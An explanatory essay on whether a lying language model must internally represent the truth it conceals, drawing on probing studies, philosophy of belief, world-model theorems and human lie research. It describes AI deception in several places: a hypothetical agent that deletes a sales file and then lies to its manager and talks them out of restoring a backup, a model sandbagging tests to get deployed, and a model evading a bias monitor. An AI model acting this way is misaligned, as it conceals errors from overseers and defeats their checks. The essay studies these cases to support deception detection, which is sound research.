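# Must a deceiving language model internally represent the truth it conceals?

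## What lying, deceiving and believing mean for a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The models sometimes give false answers. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, worry most about false answers that serve a purpose. A model that can deceive its developers could pass their tests and then behave differently in use.

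A liar arguably has to keep the truth in mind to avoid saying it, and a good liar also has to track what the listener will come to believe. If the same is true of language models, deception should leave a trace inside them that researchers might detect, since they can inspect every number a model computes. Whether it is true is partly a question for experiments and partly a question of what "lie", "deceive" and "believe" mean when the speaker is a program.

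### From text to activations

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each list separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The model uses the last token's list at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. The program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

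The model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes anew for each text. Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how each layer transforms its input, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as truth, from a model's activations alone, without the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, built probes in a fairly typical way. Berger ran about 6,200 short statements, half true and half false, through three small open models and recorded activations at the last token of each statement. Berger used most of the statements to train classifiers and find the ten most informative places in the network, then tested the finished probe on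 the remaining fifth. It classified about 90% of these correctly for Meta's Llama, 73% for Google's Gemma and 66% for Mistral, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This research often uses two measures of such detectors, which score answers by how much they look like lies. One measure is AUROC, the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and four honest answers scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

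Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, and it requires a cut-off. If every score above 0.5 counts as a lie, the detector catches one of the two lies and passes three of the four honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.625. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 raises balanced accuracy to 0.875. The AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on the ranking, so a detector can have a good AUROC and a badly placed cut-off. Averaging the two shares prevents a detector from scoring well by calling every answer honest. Such a detector would be right on four of the six answers here, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

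### Four answers to one question

One of Berger's test questions is about the diet of the hippopotamus, which eats plants. Berger wrote an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth for this question. Adding an honest mistake gives four cases to distinguish.

| Answer | What the speaker believes | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| "The hippopotamus is a herbivore." | Hippos eat plants | Honest answer |
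| "The hippopotamus is a carnivore." | Hippos eat meat | Honest mistake |
| "The hippopotamus is a carnivore." | Hippos eat plants | Lie |
| "Most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras." | Hippos eat plants | True statement meant to mislead |

A mistake and a lie can consist of the same words and differ only in what the speaker believes. Whether a language model's false statement is a lie therefore depends on what the model believes.

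*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Mahon, 2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that by the traditional definition, a person lies when they tell someone something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing this to be untrue, and the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has still lied by the traditional definition. Some philosophers drop the intention to deceive and require only an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, so a guilty student can lie to a dean who already knows the truth. The rival definitions mostly agree that a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made as if it were true, and this is enough for studying language models.

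To deceive someone is to cause them to have a false belief, whether by lying or by other means. The traditional definition adds that the deceiver must do this intentionally and must know or believe that the belief is false, which excludes honest mistakes. Unlike lying, deceiving requires success, so a lie that nobody believes is not deception. Deceiving doesn't require a false statement, as the remark about African predators shows, or any statement at all, since a packed suitcase left by the door can lead someone to believe wrongly that its owner is about to travel.

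Philosophers disagree about whether even a human deceiver must believe the opposite of what he gets someone else to believe. The encyclopedia describes a man who has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces a woman that it is, when in fact it is dangerous. Some philosophers count this as deception, so they require only that the deceiver *not believe* what he gets the other person to believe. On that version, there may be no concealed truth in the deceiver's head.

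Being wrong and lying can be measured separately. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) count a model as inaccurate when its belief differs from the facts and as lying when its statement differs from its belief. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). A test that checked only for false statements would not have separated these trends. Their definition of lying includes an intention to mislead, but they don't test for one and instead rely on the design of the scenarios to supply it.

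Unlike a human speaker, a language model chooses its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it can give a false answer even when it gives the true one a higher probability. Suppose the correct answer is "herbivore", and a model assigns it a probability of 95% and "carnivore" 5%. About one answer in twenty will be false. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that such an answer is no evidence that the model prefers falsehood, and that researchers should look at the probabilities from which the token was drawn.

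### Deception without intention

Because nobody has settled whether language models have beliefs or intentions, many researchers define AI deception by what the system does. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They state that the system need not literally have beliefs or goals. They are concerned with risk, and a pattern of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human is harmful whatever causes it. Their definition covers a chatbot that agrees with every user because training rewarded approval. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, similarly requires at minimum that a system capable of deception can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. In this account, a system has a goal if attributing that goal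 to it helps to predict what it does.

These functional definitions exclude behaviour that misleads only by chance. Shkolnikov imagines a device in which one coin flip determines whether it trades on inside information and another determines whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, it trades without admitting it, but this happens by chance and not because it misleads the user. Park and colleagues' definition excludes the device because the pattern is not systematic, and Dung's excludes it because the false belief serves no goal.

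Honest error is harder to exclude when a definition of deception leaves out belief. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, describes a model that has picked up from internet forums the false belief that there is a seahorse emoji. When a user asks whether there is one, the model says yes and links to a forum post as evidence. If the model has the goal of pleasing users, and convincing them serves that goal, then its behaviour meets Dung's condition, even though it has only passed on what it believes. Thormann adds that Dung was defining a minimal capacity, and that Dung agrees beliefs matter more in systems that have them.

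Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, which is deception chosen for its effect on what the listener believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish it from false outputs that merely respond to a cue, and from the way a stick insect misleads by its shape alone. In belief-free deception, by contrast, a system's behaviour misleads others, and persists because it misleads, though the system holds no contrary belief. The functional definitions cover both kinds, but the traditional definition excludes belief-free deception.

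### Two accounts of belief

Philosophers disagree about what it is for a person, let alone a model, to believe something. Thormann sorts the main answers into two camps. For representationalists such as Jerry Fodor, a belief is an inner state that stands for a proposition and functions as a belief, for instance by tracking the truth. For interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, to believe something is to be a system whose behaviour one can best explain or predict by attributing that belief to it. Dennett called this approach to prediction the intentional stance. Programmers often take it, for example when they say that Gemini "thinks" a project uses one software tool when it uses another, and then correct the prompt. They have made a useful prediction without looking at the model's activations.

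Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the interpretationist idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need screening for kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which a player might be the werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the models had to forecast. For each case they asked 16 different questions, some about probabilities and some calling for a decision or a bet. They used the answers to some of these questions to infer a single degree of belief for each case, then used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, by a measure that generalises AUROC. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. In these settings, then, the most capable models' answers can be predicted by treating the models as having beliefs.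 The method uses only outputs, so it doesn't show what happens inside the models.

The two accounts give different meanings to the claim that a lying model *must* represent the truth it conceals. For a representationalist, the claim is nearly true by definition, because a lie requires a contrary belief and a belief is an inner representation. No experiment could refute the claim, but one could show that a model gave a false answer without such a representation, and that the answer was therefore not a lie.

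An interpretationist gets no such guarantee. Smith and colleagues note that, on this view, an explicit inner representation may be enough for belief but is not necessary for it. Their example is a model that is just an enormous table of ready-made answers. Its behaviour might look strategically deceptive, yet a classifier working on the table's internals would find no pattern common to the lies. A more realistic example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, moves in which one piece steps aside to unmask a threat from another. Its search through possible moves can find each of these separately, with no internal variable that stands for "discovered attack". Smith and colleagues don't think language models work in quite this way; they use the example only to show that a regular pattern in behaviour need not have a single inner cause. *A problem to solve before building a deception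 detector*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises the same objection to the assumption that each belief we attribute to a model will match one variable inside it.

For the interpretationist, then, "must" is an engineering claim that networks of this kind have no other practical way to lie well. That claim could be false, and it is the one that experiments can bear on. Thormann adds that some interpretationists count a system's inner workings among the facts to be explained. For them, a probe reading is evidence of belief, but not conclusive evidence.

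### What a belief inside a model would look like

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require an inner representation. They look for one anyway, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals, while its behaviour is weak evidence of belief, partly because they can't pay it to bet honestly. They propose four conditions for calling a representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each of them to a different degree.

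The first condition is accuracy, which means that a probe's readings should mostly be correct on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. The second is coherence. If the probe reads "hippos eat plants" as true, it should read "hippos do not eat plants" as false, and rewording a statement should not change the reading. The third is uniformity, which means that the same way of reading should work across subjects such as hippos, cities and arithmetic. The last is use, which means that the model must draw on the representation when working out what to output. This can be tested by altering the activations and watching the output. In their example, a model is asked to recommend something to carry in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false changes the recommendation from an umbrella to a newspaper, the model was using that representation.

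A probe's accuracy alone proves little about whether it detects truth. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined a probe that scored over 80% on common facts, and found that its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the data included sentences with "not". The probe had detected a property that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones. Many properties could do this, such as being easy to verify online. Uniformity is also in some doubt, since other researchers found that the pattern marking truth can differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. A model might track truth in a different way for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein would grant that such a model has beliefs in some sense, but a single probe could easily miss them.

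### Stored knowledge and active representation

A person can know a childhood telephone number for decades without thinking of it, and a model can similarly have stored knowledge that it isn't actively representing. Stored knowledge is whatever the model's weights let it answer correctly in some context. An active representation is information present in its activations while it produces a particular answer.

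Ren and colleagues measure something close to stored knowledge. To find out what a model believes, they ask it about the same fact three times with no pressure to lie, add two indirect questions if the fact is yes-or-no, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. Suppose a model consistently says that the hippopotamus is a herbivore when asked neutrally, but answers "carnivore" under pressure. Its neutral answers show that it can produce the right answer, but they don't show whether "herbivore" was anywhere in its activations when it said "carnivore". The model may have worked out the true answer and then replaced it, or something in the prompt may have led directly to the false one.

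What a model reports later is poor evidence of what was active in it before, as a guessing game of Shkolnikov's shows. A user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and to reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks for the number, and the model answers "7". Suppose the game is repeated many times with randomness switched on only for the final answer. The activations up to the last question are identical in every run, yet the answers can differ, so no particular run can have been holding its own number in secret. The number was settled only when the model replied. Every new question also changes the text, and with it the activations.

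Unlike the secret number, the fact about the hippopotamus's diet was in the weights before anyone asked. This means the model could have retrieved the fact, but not that it did so when it answered "carnivore". A probe on the activations behind the false answer would give better evidence of whether it did, though a positive result would not show whether the truth played any part in producing the lie.

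## The case that a liar must keep track of the truth

Researchers usually argue in a sentence or two that a good liar must keep track of the truth. The argument has five premises when spelled out for language models.

1. A useful liar lies selectively, so it must distinguish the cases in which the truth would hurt it from the cases in which it would not.
2. It must avoid stumbling on the truth, and it must keep its story consistent with the facts its listener knows.
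3. It must foresee what the listener will conclude.
4. A system must encode whatever it must use.
5. Researchers can in principle read whatever a system encodes.

If all five hold, the activations of a good liar contain a readable trace of the truth it conceals.

### Five questions about a deleted file

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to free up space on a shared drive. On Tuesday morning the agent deletes some old logs and, by mistake, this year's sales file. It then hides the mistake from the manager, who asks it five questions.

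When the manager first asks whether the job is done, it is, and the agent does best to say so. A manager would soon catch an agent that lied about everything. Such an agent would also hide little, because anyone who knew that all its yes-or-no answers were false could reverse them. An effective liar has to tell the truth most of the time and pick out the questions on which the truth would hurt it.

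Next the manager asks whether the sales file is still on the drive. The manager could disprove a "yes" by looking, so the agent replies that the file went missing last week. The manager then asks for a list of everything the agent deleted, and the agent has to name every file except the sales file. If it picked names at random, it might include that one. Fourth, the manager asks why the drive has 500 megabytes more free space when the files on the list add up to only 460. The agent needs a harmless explanation for exactly 40 megabytes, the size of the sales file. True statements are already consistent with one another, but a liar has to check each false one against whatever the listener knows or could find out.

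Finally, the manager offers to restore Monday night's backup, just to be safe. The offer doesn't mention the sales file, but the backup contains it, and seeing it there would show the manager that the story about last week is false. The agent has to foresee this and talk the manager out of restoring the backup. Remembering its cover story would not be enough, because according to that story the file was already gone by Monday and the backup is harmless. The backup is dangerous only because the file still existed on Monday night, which is the fact the agent is hiding.

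A model could learn to say "I didn't touch the sales file" whenever anyone mentions the file, and that flat denial would still survive some interrogations. The argument that a liar must keep track of the truth gets stronger as the questions become more varied and harder to anticipate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the worst cases may be this demanding. In their view, a model with a dangerous hidden goal may have to be aware of that goal in many contexts to follow a coherent strategy across many separate conversations without anyone noticing.

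### From using the truth to reading it

If the agent had left the sales file alone, it would have no reason to object to the same offer from the manager to restore the backup. If it reliably agrees when it has left the file alone and objects when it hasn't, its activations must differ between the two cases, because identical activations would give identical probabilities for the next token.

This shows only that the activations carry enough information to tell the two cases apart when the agent answers. They don't have to contain anything like the sentence "I deleted the sales file", and a one-word denial may need very little information.

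Researchers can record every activation, so in principle they have access to whatever distinguishes the two cases. But the difference might be spread over thousands of activations in a form that no simple probe can detect.

A successful probe also would not show that the lie depended on the truth, since a probe can extract information that the model isn't using. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle neither believes them nor uses them when he buys shares.

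### How the argument developed

The argument took shape in work on a slightly different problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out whichever actions are predicted to lead to footage that people would approve of. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The paper argues that the predictor could not have forecast this footage accurately unless it in some sense "knew" about the tampering.

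This is the step from use to encoding, applied to prediction. The predictor isn't lying, and its task is harder than a liar's in one respect. It has to get the details of the footage right, while a liar can choose what to say and keep it short.

Christiano and colleagues were much less sure that anyone could extract the knowledge. The obvious plan is to add a "reporter" to the network and train it on questions about the diamond that people can already answer. The reporter might learn to translate what the predictor has computed into human terms, or it might learn to give the answer that a person watching the footage would believe. These two reporters would give the same answers throughout training and differ only when the footage fools people, which is when the answer matters most. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the work, described the core difficulty as learning to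 map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for internal knowledge of the truth in real language models. A model that learns by imitating people may reproduce their errors, and one that learns from human ratings may make errors that the raters can't detect. They therefore searched the model's activations instead of relying on its answers. Rather than use labelled examples of true and false statements, they used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false, a property that truth shares with few other features.

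They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no, and trained a probe to assign the two statements probabilities *p* and *q*. Training minimised a penalty:

(1 − *p* − *q*)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

The left-hand term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The right-hand term stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. For the pair "hippos eat plants" and "hippos do not eat plants", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

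The resulting probes were often over 80% accurate, and on average slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. They also did well when the prompt pushed a model towards false answers, which matters most for lie detection. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that on simple sentences such probes mostly learned to detect negation rather than truth.

Burns expects even models with more knowledge than any human to keep a feature for truth. A model that has read a series of true statements should predict that more will follow, so working out whether a text is true helps it to predict the next word. Suppose a very capable model can answer questions that no human can, and it reads a list of them, each followed by the right answer. It should continue with more right answers, which requires recognising that the earlier ones were right. Burns put the chance that this is correct at 75% to 80%,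 but most of that came from cases in which researchers would first have to prompt the model suitably or adjust its training. Such a model would probably also represent what a human would say, and researchers would have to distinguish the two features.

The most direct recent statement of the argument appears in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The team concedes that a model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when someone asks whether it is misaligned. But they think that deceiving only when the model will not be caught, or inventing plausible excuses for suspicious behaviour, "likely requires a consistent, strong internal representation of the truth being concealed". They also expect the model to represent the fact that it is being deceptive. The five premises don't support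 this further claim, because the agent in the example could use the fact that it deleted the file to plan its answers without anything inside it marking those answers as lies.

FAR.AI's team also trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny this habit unless the user supplied a password. Since the model can reveal the habit, they consider it reasonable to say that the model "knows" about it. This establishes that the knowledge is stored, but not that the model actively represents the habit while denying it.

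Cooney and colleagues write that "the intuitive case remains strong" and that models probably encode whether their current output is honest. They hold this view even though most of their detectors did badly on models they had trained to lie.

### What the theorems prove

Several mathematical results seem to support this claim more firmly than intuition does. The oldest is in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator keeps some quantity under control, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby proved that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning roughly that the two share a structure. They concluded that the brain, so far as it is successful and efficient at keeping an animal alive, must learn by forming models of its environment.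 If lying is a way of regulating what a listener believes, a good liar would apparently have to contain a model of the facts.

Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't show that every good regulator is a model, despite its title. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that it covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises a more damaging objection. Conant and Ashby proved, under strong assumptions, that such a regulator follows a fixed rule, always responding to the same state in the same way, and they counted this rule as the model. But a rule that gives the same response to every state would also qualify. An agent that answers every question with "I didn't touch the sales file" follows such a rule, so it could count as a model of the facts without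 containing any information about them. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Virgo and colleagues proved a version that applies much more widely. Whenever an agent regulates something successfully, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs that it holds about its environment and updates in response to what it senses. But these beliefs may be trivial, and another observer might attribute different ones to the same agent. An interpretationist about belief may welcome this result, but it gives researchers no particular pattern to look for in a model's activations.

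Richens and colleagues also proved a stronger theorem of their own. They consider a world with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state the world is in. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that on every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who knows how the agent would act on these goals can then work out the probability *P* of any transition, with an error of at most

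√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gives the agent a choice of bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of tries. The agent can go left and aim for the door to open at most *k* times in 50 tries, or go right and aim for it to open more than *k* times. A competent agent goes right when *k* is small and left when *k* is large, switching at about *k* = 35, so an observer can infer from the switch that the door opens on about 70% of tries. With δ at 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps, and to about 0.02 for goals of up to 1,001. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, a similar method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

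*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had already proved that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem about goals to agents that see only part of their world. The extension also covers agents that act partly at random, as language models do, provided they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. It requires competence at far fewer goals than the original theorem.

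None of this applies to a narrow deceiver, such as a model whose developers have trained it to deny a single fact. It has one goal, which it achieves in one step by saying "No", and it does not have to cope with changed circumstances. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at goals that end with its next action without having learned anything about the probabilities that govern its world. World models become necessary only for goals that take several steps, such as surviving an open-ended interrogation.

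Even when a liar is versatile, the theorems give more support to the premise that it must foresee consequences, including its listener's reactions, than to the claim that it must represent the particular fact it hides. The theorems concern the rules by which the world changes, such as what happens when someone restores a backup. Whether the sales file is gone is a fact about the world's present state, which Richens and colleagues assume their agent can see.

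These results also don't establish anything about activations. The world model that Richens and colleagues recover is implicit in the agent's policy, the complete rule for what it would do in every situation. An outsider reconstructs the model from the agent's choices across many goals. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that the agent uses this model, for instance to plan. In the terms of the last section, their result concerns something close to stored knowledge, and it doesn't follow that the truth is active while the agent gives a particular false answer.

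### Why a model would track the truth at all

Even if a model can lie without representing the truth, it may represent it anyway because the truth is useful for so much else. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a model whose training rewards only good predictions may come to track the truth because doing so improves its predictions. They compare it to an investor who cares only about her returns but still needs accurate beliefs about companies to earn them. They are responding to critics who think that a language model can't be tracking truth because all it does is predict the next word.

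The agent that deleted the sales file needed a record of what was on the drive to do its job, so its lies could draw on a record that already existed. This supports the case for a readable trace. FAR.AI's team similarly argue that entirely new representations are hard for a model to learn late in training, and that suppressing existing ones tends to damage its abilities. They infer that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model that evades probes.

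But the truth can be useful in general without being useful for every answer. Levinstein and Herrmann cite evolutionary models in which an organism does better by misperceiving what it stands to gain, and others in which it does better by acting without learning about its surroundings. Deception can create similar conditions. If a stock denial always works, training does not reward a model for checking the facts before producing it.

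Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Since the pressure to track truth varies with context, they suggest varying it deliberately. Researchers could ask a model to think hard about a statement before reading its activations, and see whether a probe then detects the truth more easily.

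## The case that a falsehood can be a trained reflex

Some falsehoods that look like strategic deception may be learned responses to a cue. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind raise this concern about the examples researchers use to test deception detectors. They argue that a false answer alone isn't enough to determine whether the model chose it for its effect on the listener or produced it out of habit, and that the two might have little in common inside the network. They don't deny that a model could deceive strategically.

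### Stick insects, dogs and poker players

Smith and colleagues separate the cases by adapting a scheme that Mitchell and Thompson published in 1986 for deception in animals. Deception at the lowest level is passive. A stick insect, for instance, can't stop misleading predators. The machine-learning counterpart is an image generator trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts the generator until the second network classifies its images as real. The generator then "tricks" that network with every image, without deciding anything on a particular occasion.

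Conditioned deception is a response to particular circumstances. An opossum that feels threatened plays dead by instinct. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then run out to play in the garden. The whining gives its owner a false belief, but the dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a language model can be fine-tuned (trained further, usually on a smaller set of examples) to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice. Smith and colleagues think such a model is probably just executing a trained response and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

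At the highest level, called complex or tactical deception, the deceiver acts to influence what someone else thinks. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to fold, and she would play differently against someone she expected to call. The AI counterpart is strategic deception, as when a model deliberately does badly on a test because it reasons that a poor score makes it more likely to be deployed.

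One way to tell whether a falsehood is a habit or a tactic is to change what the listener believes. A dog that keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it is probably acting out of habit. Similarly, if Alice says she has just looked up the answer, a strategic liar would have little reason to keep lying to her, so a model that still answers wrongly is probably responding to her name.

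Other cases are harder to classify. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its bias, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but say this would need investigation. They also cite a case in which researchers found evidence that a simple mechanism triggered apparently complex behaviour in a model trained to "unlearn" certain knowledge.

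This scheme classifies deception by whether the deceiver takes account of the listener's mind, so a falsehood can count as a habit and still depend on the truth. The Alice model might work out the right answer to each question and then avoid it, without considering what Alice will think. Such habits count against the claim that a deceiver must represent the truth only if a model can also produce them without working out the right answer.

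### How fine-tuning could install a false answer

Suppose a model can write good Welsh and its developer wants it to deny this. The developer collects several hundred differently worded questions about whether it knows Welsh and pairs each with the reply "No, I can't write Welsh." A training program runs the model on one question and measures the probability of that reply, which is low at first. The program then calculates which small change to each weight would raise that probability, makes those changes, and moves on to the next question. After enough rounds, the model reliably says no.

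The program scores only the reply, so any internal route to "No" scores the same. The network could retrieve the fact that it can write Welsh, register that it should hide this, and output the opposite. A shorter route links the cue directly to the output. Attention carries information to the last token that the question is about ability and mentions Welsh, and a later layer responds by raising the probability of "No". This route doesn't depend on whether the model can write Welsh. A model that had never seen Welsh could learn to give the same reply in the same way, although its reply would be true.

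If a model's denial that it knows Welsh is a trained reflex, the model has stored knowledge of Welsh but doesn't use it to produce the denial. Something similar may already happen by accident. Companies train models to refuse certain requests, and Smith and colleagues note that models sometimes deny abilities they clearly have in other contexts, but leave open whether the models are aware of this.

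The Alice model is a less clear example. If its training covers a fixed list of questions, it can learn a false answer to each. But if it must also give wrong answers to yes-or-no questions it has never seen, Alice's name isn't enough, because it indicates that the answer should be wrong but not which answer is wrong. Smith and colleagues also raise the possibility that training leads such a model to believe that the cue changes which answer is right, in which case it would be mistaken rather than lying.

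Some indirect evidence suggests that trained lies are often shallow. Models trained to lie tend not to maintain the lie, and many admit it when asked whether they just lied. This would be odd if the model were lying strategically, but it is unsurprising if its training covered the lie and not the follow-up question.

All this shows that training doesn't require the truth to be active when the model gives its false answer, though it might be active anyway. A model learns to recall facts long before anyone fine-tunes it to lie, and it may still recall them automatically as it reads a question, even when its answer no longer depends on them. Only measurements on models trained to lie can show how often this happens.

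### A machine that looks up every answer

The extreme case is the enormous table of stored answers that Smith and colleagues imagine. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in 1981, and philosophers now call it Blockhead. Someone could build a version by running a language model on a huge number of prompts and storing its replies. The table would retrieve lies and true answers the same way, by matching the prompt to an entry, without working out the truth.

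The table's lies could still be well chosen, because the language model that filled it may have used the truth to choose them. Similarly, the developer behind the Welsh denial knew which answer was false and wrote the examples accordingly. So a system can lie about exactly the facts that need hiding without distinguishing them from other facts when it answers, because a developer or another model has already selected them. This weakens the first premise of the argument that a liar must keep track of the truth.

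Nobody could build the complete table. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that storing every possible reply of OpenAI's GPT-3 would take vastly more bits than the observable universe has atoms. GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 4 × 10⁸⁴ (50,000¹⁸) prompts of just 18 tokens, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but the number of sensible conversations also multiplies with each added word. A table small enough to build would have gaps, and a persistent questioner would find them. Smith and colleagues use the full table only as an illustration, and add that a real system could be "more-or-less blockheaded".

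A small table of stored answers may be enough for a narrow lie. Hiding one fact from someone who asks about it in a few predictable ways takes only a few entries, and a safety test that always uses the same questions is highly predictable.

### What practice does to human lies

People can also turn a lie into something like a habit, though lying normally takes them longer than telling the truth. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) pooled 114 studies in which 3,307 people gave true and deceptive responses on a computer. In the studies that reported average times, deceptive responses took 115 milliseconds longer. The effect remained large after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished because they found little.

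The usual explanation for why lying takes effort is that a liar has to keep the truth in mind while stopping it from slipping out, which closely resembles the argument about language models. *Telling Lies*, a 2013 paper on the subject, adds that a liar often has to choose among several possible lies and check that the chosen one is plausible.

Practice appears to reduce the delay, at least for particular lies. In *Learning to Lie*, Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012) asked 42 students yes-or-no questions about what they had done that day, such as whether they had drunk water. The colour of the answer labels signalled whether to lie. In training, one group lied on 75% of the questions, a second on 50% and a third on 25%. To produce these proportions, the researchers had the first group lie every time on half of the questions, about six times per question, and had the third group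 always answer those same questions truthfully.

All three groups then went back to lying half the time. On the practised questions, lying now took 24 milliseconds longer than telling the truth in the group that had lied most, 131 in the middle group and 269 in the group that had lied least. On the remaining questions, the groups no longer differed significantly. The students had apparently become quicker only at the lies they had practised, as one would expect if they had learned to pair each question with its false answer.

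With only 14 people in each group, this evidence is suggestive at best. The frequent liars already had the shortest delay on those questions before training, at 111 milliseconds. The groups differed significantly in how much their error rates changed, but not in how much their response times changed. Van Bockstaele and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which practice made no difference, though its participants alternated between blocks of lies and blocks of truths, which may have cancelled out the effect of practice.

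A well-prepared lie may be easier to tell than the truth. In *Types of deception revealed by individual differences in cognitive abilities*, Morgan, LeSage and Kosslyn (2009) had people invent and memorise a false version of a holiday or a work experience. Participants took 1,345 milliseconds on average to answer questions from the memorised story and 1,523 to answer truthfully, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Lies they made up on the spot took about as long as the truth.

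Anna Foerster's team at the University of Würzburg found a clearer reversal, which Fradera (2018) describes in *Cognitive approach to lie detection rendered useless by made-up alibi*. Thirty-six people secretly drew shapes on a sheet of paper, tore it up and hid the pieces. They then learned an alibi that they had emailed a file from a USB stick. When questioned, they gave the alibi faster and more accurately than the truth. Fradera suggests that the alibi either weakened the memory of what had happened or became the first thing to come to mind. The design may explain part of the result, because participants told the truth about their mission only when a cue told them to reverse their usual answer, and reversing an answer may itself take time.

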